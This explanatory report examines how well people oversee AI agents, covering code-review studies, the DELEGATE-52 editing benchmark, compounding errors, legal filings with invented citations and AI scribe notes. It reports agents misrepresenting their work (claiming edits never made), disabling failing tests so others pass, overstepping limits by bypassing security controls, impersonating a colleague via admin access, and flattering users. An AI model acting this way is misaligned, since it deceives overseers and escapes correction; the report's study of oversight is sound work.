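The type of check made a large difference. Across both rounds, participants did only generic checks in 23 tasks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code, and they missed the defect in all 23. In 35 tasks, their checks produced evidence that exposed the defect, and they fixed it in 26. In five of the other nine, they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

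A good test for the gym accounts was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. The supplied example did not reveal the mistake, and a test with a cancelled charge would not have either, although the requirements also covered cancellations. A useful check therefore started from a specific requirement and used an input for which the wrong code would give a visibly wrong answer.

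Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of people who caught the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. Confidence also barely fell in the second round, after participants had seen their earlier mistakes.

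A likely reason is that people based their confidence on evidence that couldn't distinguish correct code from code with a silent defect, since both pass the basic tests and handle the supplied example. One participant said they had assumed the solution was correct because the tests passed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found the same habit in interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

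*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 86 Python programmers who judged assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and were about equally confident in both cases.

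In the silent-defect study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, which is a check rate of 92% in the formula. They fixed the defect in 28 of those 65, a catch rate of about 43% if a fix counts as a catch. If an agent left a silent defect in 5% of its functions, reviewers like these would let through defects in about 3% of all functions. The study can't show how common such defects are in real work, because the researchers planted them. Two of every three tasks began with faulty code, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual, but some said they put in less effort because nothing was at stake.

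The check rate on real projects is probably lower. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents wrote for popular projects, and found no record of a human taking part in the review for 84% of them. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so this figure may overstate how much went unread. But 69% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

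### Are people being pushed out of the loop?

Companies and regulators often respond to the risks of AI agents by requiring a "human in the loop", someone who supervises the agent and can stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent weakens the abilities people need to supervise it.

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and code faster than its user can follow, so the user tires and approves things without thinking. Because the agent does the work, the user also knows less about the code and, as Bainbridge warned, loses the practice needed to step in. They add that companies may make this worse by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simplified plans that discourage scrutiny, and the next users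 will check even less.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is what one would expect if long runs of prompts dull attention. But a decline within one session may reflect tiredness or habit, which a break could cure, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research in other fields and users' own reports. In the silent-defect study, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing defects than people who rarely did, but 36 participants are too few to rule out a decline.

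The training loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and don't measure it in any real system. It is still plausible, given evidence that Claude.ai users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

Records of real coding sessions show that users often intervene. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after 50.2% of prompts, mostly by asking for corrections after it finished a step. Wu and colleagues also cite usage data in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but interrupted the agent more often. These findings, along with the 39% of plans that users reject, suggest that developers have shifted much of their attention from single commands to the overall direction of the work.

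However, people can object only to problems they notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The claim that people no longer oversee agents is therefore too strong for visible errors, but much more convincing for errors that are hard to notice.

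Mitchell and colleagues answer another objection, that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for users to catch up. The second round of the silent-defect study suggests that people can learn to check better, but its participants had just seen which of their solutions were wrong, and everyday users seldom get that feedback.

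Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would change how people review. Users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, or review related actions together. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Anthropic's tester study was in effect a large trial of planting errors. This method also measures how many errors reviewers miss, but it is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may get better at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue for using the remedies together but don't test whether the combination works.

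It may also help to ask people for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and should instead make decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk and whether it can be undone. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment.

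Fewer prompts may not be enough, though. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18.

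## Document editing: errors that build up over long delegated tasks

Developers can run a coding agent's work and see whether it passes some tests, but most documents can't be checked this way. When an assistant reorganises a ledger or a set of recipes, the surest way to check that nothing has changed or gone missing is to compare the new version with the old one. Few people will do that after every edit in a long series, so an early mistake can remain through many later edits.

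### Measuring damage without a human reader

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document remains intact after a long series of edits by an AI model. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, computer code, crystallography, music notation and textile patterns. The researchers collected about six real documents for each domain, most 1,500 to 4,000 words long, and wrote five to ten editing tasks for each document.

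Every editing task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, keeping a record of the original order, and then merge the files back into one ledger. A perfect model would end up with the document it started from, so any difference from the original is damage the model caused. Nobody has to write out the correct result of each edit or read what the model produced.

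An edit and its reversal make one round trip. The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, cycling through the tasks. The model began each interaction in a fresh session and received the document as the previous interaction had left it, along with some related files it didn't need. Nobody checked or corrected anything along the way.

Each domain has its own program for scoring the result. The program breaks the document into parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and compares them with the original, ignoring most differences in formatting. The researchers tested each program by deleting parts of a document and making sure that the score fell at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

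The method can overrate a model that carries out only part of an edit, because that model has less to undo. A model acting as judge classified about one in six steps as partly done, so the scores may be somewhat too high. But the test is also harsher than ordinary work, since few people have a document restructured 20 times without looking at it.

### How much the models damaged

After 20 interactions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of document content. Most of the other 16 models did worse. The table shows the scores of four OpenAI models and the share of runs with a severe loss, meaning the score fell by at least ten percentage points in a single round trip.

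| Model | Preserved after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 79.5% |

The best and worst of these models are about 5 points apart after two interactions and 22 points apart after 20. A short trial would therefore have greatly understated the difference between them. When the researchers extended some runs to 100 interactions, the losses slowed but continued, and GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%.

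Scores also fell faster on longer documents. In a separate test of GPT 5.4 in five domains, documents of roughly 750 words scored 97.3% after two interactions and 91.4% after 20. Documents ten times as long scored 90.1% and 59.9%. In the main experiment, GPT 5.4's final score was 71.5%. Removing unneeded files raised it to 77.8%, and letting the model run code and edit files directly lowered it to 68.3%.

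Losses also depended on the type of document. Python files lost less than 1% on average, according to *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a May 2026 blog post from Microsoft Research. Models did worst on documents in ordinary prose with a varied vocabulary, which are also the hardest to check automatically.

The post responds to the attention the study received. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add verification loops and specialised tools, which the study's simple setup lacked. This is a fair reason not to treat 25% as the damage rate of any particular product. But Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much these additions help, and Microsoft sells such systems.

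The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so the newest models probably preserve more. Long tasks were still hard for GPT-5.5, a slightly later model, in *DocOps* (2026), a different benchmark of document work. It passed 72.5% of tasks at the easiest level, which involve local edits, but only 23.7% at the hardest, where it had to keep track of a document through a whole workflow. Because DocOps measures completed tasks instead of preserved content, it can't show whether the 25% has fallen.

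### How errors compound

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are so much harder than short ones. Suppose each step has the same probability *r* of being right, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The probability that all *n* steps are right is then *r* multiplied by itself *n* times:

probability of a flawless run = *r*ⁿ

| Each step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
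|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% of the time | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An assistant that gets 99% of its steps right will make at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step tasks. To finish 90% of those tasks without a mistake, it would have to get no more than about one step in 475 wrong.

The DELEGATE-52 results show, however, that real steps are not independent. GPT 5.4 suffered a severe loss in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If the risk had been the same in every round trip, 78% of runs would have had a severe loss by the tenth, but only 55.2% did. Some documents are easier than others, and those that avoid a severe loss in the first few edits tend to be the easy ones. The tasks also began to repeat, which seems to help. In a related test, GPT 5.4 preserved about 87% of the content when it repeated a single edit and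 its reversal ten times, compared with 67% when the tasks varied.

The constant-risk formula can also be too optimistic. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal (2026) tested nine older or smaller models on synthetic tasks of different lengths. In one task, a model had to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of 8-step chains. A 16-step chain is like two 8-step chains, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%. The actual rate was 13%. Each figure seems to rest on only about 15 attempts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Across all the tasks and models, a constant-risk curve was still the best fit of three simple curves in 28 of 36 cases, so it is a reasonable first approximation.

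Errors also affect the steps that come after them. If a model deletes a column in its second edit, it can't follow a later instruction to sort by that column. Such cases accounted for about 8% of the worst-scoring steps in DELEGATE-52. Mistakes may also influence a model that can see its own earlier work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates from a manual review that something like it occurred in 20% to 48% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The paper warns that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

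This kind of spread makes flawed runs worse, but it does not change the chance of a flawless run because it begins only after the first mistake. Running each step without memory of the others would keep past mistakes from influencing the model, but *LEAD* (2026) found that extreme isolation makes local errors irreversible, since no later step can correct them.

Errors build up more slowly when an assistant repairs some of them. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, made errors in most of its runs on two benchmarks and later recovered from 18.7% of the faulty steps. If an assistant that gets 99% of steps right repaired one in five of its mistakes, the share of 50-step tasks that end without an uncorrected error would rise from 61% to 67%. Stronger models may well recover more often.

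An agent can fail to correct itself even when it has the information to do so. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. The original fault typically appeared about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

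The paper opens with an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner's. It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures come from failed runs only, so they exclude errors that agents corrected in time. Wang and colleagues also used a language model for the annotation. They partially checked its results against human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 of those runs, the model placed the origin of the error earlier than the human label did.

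### Why rare, severe errors are hard to notice

In individual DELEGATE-52 runs, models preserved nearly everything in some round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These severe losses accounted for at least 80% of the total damage for every model. The average scores don't show this pattern because they fall smoothly. Stronger models had fewer severe losses, and had them later.

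This pattern can mislead someone who checks only occasionally. Suppose one assistant gets two lines wrong in every 100-line ledger, while another produces nine perfect ledgers out of ten and gets 20 lines wrong in the tenth. Both get 2% of lines wrong on average. An accountant who carefully reads one ledger from the first assistant will probably find a mistake and start to watch for others. A ledger from the second assistant has a 90% chance of being perfect. Even after reading five of them, the accountant has a 59% chance of having seen no errors.

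The same thing can happen within one long task. In DELEGATE-52, 86% of GPT 5.4's runs had no severe loss in the first round trip, but nearly half of those runs had one later. Someone who checked only the first round trip would have missed these later losses.

Once someone opens the bad ledger, 20 errors should be easier to spot than two. So the main problem is a low check rate among wrong outputs. But the type of damage can also lower the catch rate. In the weakest models, around 70% of the damage was missing content, which people may notice because the document gets shorter. In Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, only about a quarter was missing content. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, which takes a close reading to find.

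Automated checks can be fooled in the same way. In the DELEGATE-52 study, language models asked to compare the damaged documents with the originals tended to rate the damaged versions too highly because the two looked alike. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word files, likewise exposes failures that checks of the visible text or screenshots miss.

### The failures that users report

DELEGATE-52 measures damage to content, but an assistant can also fail in how it goes about a task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Shravika Mittal, Jennifer Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 6,623 descriptions of "delegation failures", in which an agent doesn't carry out the work the way the user expected, and sorted them into 23 categories and seven groups.

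| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on long after progress has stopped |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Making a change that is hard to undo without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows |
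| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Disabling failing tests so that the rest pass |

Misrepresentation matters most for people who rarely check outputs, because many of them rely on the agent's summary. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting that it had updated that file. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to check the file.

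The shares show what people post about, not how often each failure happens, and people don't post about errors they never notice. Most of the posts came from communities focused on coding or on running models at home. The researchers also excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task, so much of the damage in DELEGATE-52 would not count.

Users also often failed to recall problems without prompting. The researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed them, and only about half described a specific delegation failure. After reading concrete scenarios, many more recognised failures they had experienced. For example, 13 of the 16 people who were asked about excessive flattery or apology had encountered it, but no one in the study had mentioned it unprompted. An employer who only asks staff whether the assistant has caused any problems will therefore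 miss many of them.

Participants also rated the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. These included bypassing security controls and taking important actions without permission. The ratings reflect the perceptions of 14 to 17 people per category, some of whom were imagining a failure they had never experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but this may be partly because they could only know about failures they had noticed.

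### When to check within a task

If errors can enter at any point and then spread, someone who checks only the finished work may have to throw much of it away. Checking every step would avoid this but take up most of the time the assistant saves. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for finding the best compromise between these two approaches.

In an initial study of eight people using commercial agents, most looked at the final result and, if it seemed wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point on.

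The model needs four inputs for each step: the probability that the agent gets it right, the time a user takes to confirm that the work so far is correct, the time to inspect a single step when searching for an error, and the time the agent takes to redo a step. (The time spent explaining the correction doesn't affect where the checks should go, because someone has to correct every error eventually.)

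Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is the sum of three parts:

1. the time to confirm the work at step *j*
2. the probability that all the steps since *i* are right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from *j*
3. for each step *m* between them, the probability that the first error is at *m*, multiplied by the time to find and correct it, redo steps *m* to *j*, and finish from there

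The expected time to finish from *j* depends on where the later checks go, so the program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each possible starting point, it picks the next check that gives the lowest expected time. The best plan tends to have more checks when steps are less reliable or take longer to redo, and fewer when confirmation takes longer.

The researchers' online shopping task, for instance, had eight steps, each of which took the agent 20 seconds to redo. If the first error is at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the error is at step 7, the early check doesn't reduce the redoing, but it leaves the user fewer steps to search for the error.

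Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. With the extra checks, tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, almost the same time when it came in the middle, and 4.5% longer when it came late.

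The benefit would probably be smaller with a better agent. The researchers assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, so it would complete only about a third of tasks without an error. In the experiment, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The study also compared the model's schedule only with a single final check, so it can't show whether people would have done just as well with checks at regular intervals.

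The model's more serious limitation for document editing is that it considers only time and assumes users will recognize a wrong result when they see it. Even in the first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and reviewers of code with silent defects missed far more. Missing an error at an early check can do extra harm, because the model then treats everything before that point as correct and directs later searches elsewhere. Time is also a poor measure of potential harm when an agent is about to send an email or permanently delete a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before such actions, however reliable the agent seems.

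Saving a copy of the document at each check would make later errors easier to find, since the user could look at what had changed instead of rereading the whole text. After an agent went beyond its task, one participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues began reviewing a list of the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

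## Court filings with invented citations

Errors in a long document can go unread for years, but a legal brief goes to an opponent who wants to discredit it. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and AI assistants sometimes hallucinate these, either making up a case or attributing something false to a real one. Judges have exposed enough of these errors for researchers to count them, but the count is a poor measure of how often they happen.

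### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that Mata's first lawyer was not admitted to the federal court that heard the case. That lawyer kept drafting the briefs, while a colleague at the same firm became the lawyer of record and vouched for the filings.

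Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents and did not check that they were real. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. Avianca's lawyers spotted the problem, but Mata's lawyers stood by the citations and gave the court supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an invented opinion (Justia, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, 2023). He punished them largely for what they did after the citations were challenged, when they could have admitted the mistake.

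### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It had 116 entries that May (Willison, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. A warning and a large fine each count as one entry.

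Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries.

| Group | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 | 68% of all entries |
| Other countries | 692 | 32% of all entries |
| US: people representing themselves | 885 | 59% of US entries |
| US: lawyers | 587 | 39% of US entries |
| US: others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% of US entries |

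Charlotin told Robert that US court information is more accessible, which partly explains the large American share. According to *Pro Se Automation*, people without a lawyer brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, yet they account for 59% of the US entries. They may well make more of these errors, but the gap may also arise because they use AI more often or face closer scrutiny.

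*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has a similar split, with 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents provisionally attributed to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

### Why courts expose these errors

A citation gives a case's name and where to find it, so someone with a good legal database can quickly check whether the case exists. The opponent has a strong reason to check, because a fake precedent damages the filing side's argument and credibility. The judge does too, since a ruling based on a nonexistent case could be overturned. If either finds a fake, the judge may describe it in a public decision.

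Scientific papers also cite sources, but their reviewers have less to gain from checking them. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes an investigation that sampled 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. The detection company GPTZero scanned submissions and found 50 with invented citations that the peer reviewers had not flagged.

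Courts also miss some fake citations. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce case in which a trial judge unwittingly adopted bogus citations from a lawyer's draft order. Judges and opponents are also short of time, and an opponent without a lawyer may have no access to a commercial legal database.

Other errors are harder to find than a case that doesn't exist. A brief may cite a real case for something the case never decided, or give the wrong page. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted five types of error in excerpts from legal briefs, added real examples of AI-written case summaries, and had AI agents look for the errors. An agent using GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all the errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

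Only 40.8% of the passages that agent flagged contained one of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Code, using the later model Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but caught only 62.8% of the errors. Some false alarms occurred because CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, is incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the correct citations missing from it. People who can't afford a commercial database have the same problem. In Canada, where a free national database covers most recent decisions, one court described checking a citation as a simple search.

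### A count without a denominator

The database can't give an error rate because it includes only some of the errors and doesn't count how many filings were written with AI. A case enters the database only if someone files an invented citation, someone else notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Very different situations can therefore produce the same total, as in this hypothetical example.

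| Filings written with AI | Share with an invented citation | Share of those noticed | Share of noticed cases that reach the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 400,000 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 100% | 50% | 1,000 |

Unnoticed filings with invented citations number 18,000 in the second row and zero in the third. The noticed cases are also not a random sample, which is the verification bias described earlier.

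Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and the recorded number is small. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the federal total in his database at about 720 in early June 2026. *Pro Se Automation* covers roughly 4.6 million federal civil cases over about 21 years, or more than 200,000 a year. Even if all 720 entries came from a single year, they would be about one in 300 of that year's cases. But this is closer to a minimum than an estimate because, according to the UNC post, the public sees only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it.

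Nobody has a good figure for how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, but one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Complaints, which open a lawsuit, also tend to cite fewer cases than later briefs.

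Growth in the database is just as hard to interpret, because more people now use AI to write filings and more judges and opponents know to look for fakes. Charlotin also began collecting cases nearly two years after Mata, so he may have missed more of the early ones.

The number of decisions per quarter has recently fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but he adds decisions as he finds them, so the latest figures could still rise. Judges may also be writing about fewer of the fakes they see.

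Liu and colleagues tested models directly, giving 92 legal drafting prompts to eight that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one fake, if the errors were independent. The test included no models from 2026, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation for this year's decline.

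### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors remain in a set of documents, even if no reviewer can find them all. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two people separately check the same set of briefs. Reviewer A finds 30 errors and reviewer B finds 20, of which 12 are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, then B's 20 errors are about 40% of the total, which must be about 50. In general:

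estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

Here the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 errors. Together the reviewers have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors, so about 12 remain. The method also gives each reviewer's catch rate, 60% for A and 40% for B, without a perfect reviewer for comparison.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a more careful formula for two people who each try to find everything. For this example it gives about 14 missed errors, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the real number could easily be 6 or 22.

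The simple formula assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. This fails if B sees A's notes. It also fails if some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. In both cases the lists overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. The opposite can happen if the reviewers have different specialities and so find different errors, but reviewers missing the same errors is the more common worry. Webster and Kemp note that two searchers who both miss a hard-to-find group will overestimate how complete their search was.

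Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, described in the section on coding agents, shows how large this bias can be. The human testers blocked 143 commands, the automated check blocked 937, and 137 of these were blocked by both. The formula gives a total of 978 dangerous commands, 35 of them missed by both. The actual total was 1,053, with 110 missed by both.

The same problem would arise with legal briefs, where two reviewers would probably both find a nonexistent case and both overlook a subtle misreading of a real one. False alarms would instead make the estimate too high, because when each reviewer wrongly flags different citations, the lists get longer but the overlap doesn't. Someone therefore has to confirm every reported error before using the formula.

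An opponent and a judge can't serve as the two reviewers, because the judge often looks at a citation only after the opponent has challenged it. In early June 2026, the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797 decisions that discussed suspected hallucinations, and Charlotin's database had 1,058 from the US. Comparing these lists could help estimate how many such decisions exist, but not how many fake citations the courts never noticed.

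### Sanctions and rules

Judge Castel applied a federal rule that limits a penalty to what is needed to deter the same conduct by the lawyer or others. His fine does not seem to have deterred many people. In Vaquill's count, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Greater use of AI and closer scrutiny could explain much of the rise, but the fine did not end the practice.

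Some penalties have since become much heavier. The largest in Vaquill's count, from an Oregon case, is about $110,000, including legal costs. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. But most cases end more mildly. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries list a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. A professional sanction is listed in 116 entries.

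A fine deters people only if they expect to be caught. If a lawyer thinks that one in 20 fakes gets noticed, a $3,000 fine has an expected cost of $150 per fake, which may be less than the value of the time needed to check a long brief. The damage to a lawyer's reputation could matter more than the fine. Fines also can't deter people who don't know that AI invents cases, and courts have found that many people representing themselves don't know this.

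Even getting caught does not always make lawyers check their citations. Masnick (2026) describes how lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, responded to a court challenge over fake cases by filing a corrected brief that contained more of them. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 federal ruling that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct".

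Some courts now require filers to confirm that they have checked their citations. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in Texas and California. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one. Another appeals court imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned.

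It is unclear how much a certificate adds. Lawyers who sign federal filings are already responsible for their contents, and Mata's lawyer of record vouched for briefs with citations he hadn't checked. It is similarly unclear how much a signature adds to an AI-drafted medical note. A certificate might still help if it reminds people to check, or if people without a lawyer learn from it that AI can invent cases.

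None of these sources compares filings before and after such a rule. The fall in Charlotin's quarterly numbers isn't enough to establish whether the rule reduces invented citations, since the fall began before Florida's rule could have had much effect, and a rule that made opponents more vigilant could even raise the count. A better test would be to take random samples of filings from before and after the change, look up every citation, and do the same in a state without a rule. One possible comparison is North Carolina, whose Supreme Court has left the matter to individual districts, according to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*.

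Such a test should also include filings from before ChatGPT, because people made citation errors then too. Liu and colleagues' agents found more than ten typos in citations from pre-ChatGPT briefs. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses this approach for research papers. It treats the earlier rate of citations that match no known work as a baseline and attributes the later excess to AI.

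## Medical notes: estimating an error rate from a sample

Hospitals can estimate an AI system's error rate because they can list every note it has drafted and check a sample. Nobody can calculate such a rate from the fake citations that happen to be discovered in court. An AI scribe records a patient's visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinic note, which the doctor should then correct and sign. Other doctors may later rely on that note for the patient's drugs, allergies and diagnoses, so an error can harm the patient long after the visit.

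### The UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to assess about 20 drafts from their own visits, ten on each of two days. The physicians assessed 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total.

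For each draft, they reported whether the scribe had left something out, made something up, wrongly included or attributed something that was said, or shown bias. They then rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Ratings of 4 and 5 meant a risk of serious harm.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
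| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

One of the serious errors was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. Another draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication.

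These errors were in drafts that the physicians could still correct. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The amount of editing varied widely between physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

Two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problems, so a physician who left a draft unedited may still have read it. But any error in an unedited draft went into the patient's record. If the 143 unedited notes contained serious errors as often as the assessed drafts did, about eight of them had one. The real number could be lower if physicians left the best drafts unedited, or higher if the drafts they left unedited were the ones they hadn't read.

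### From 19 drafts to a range

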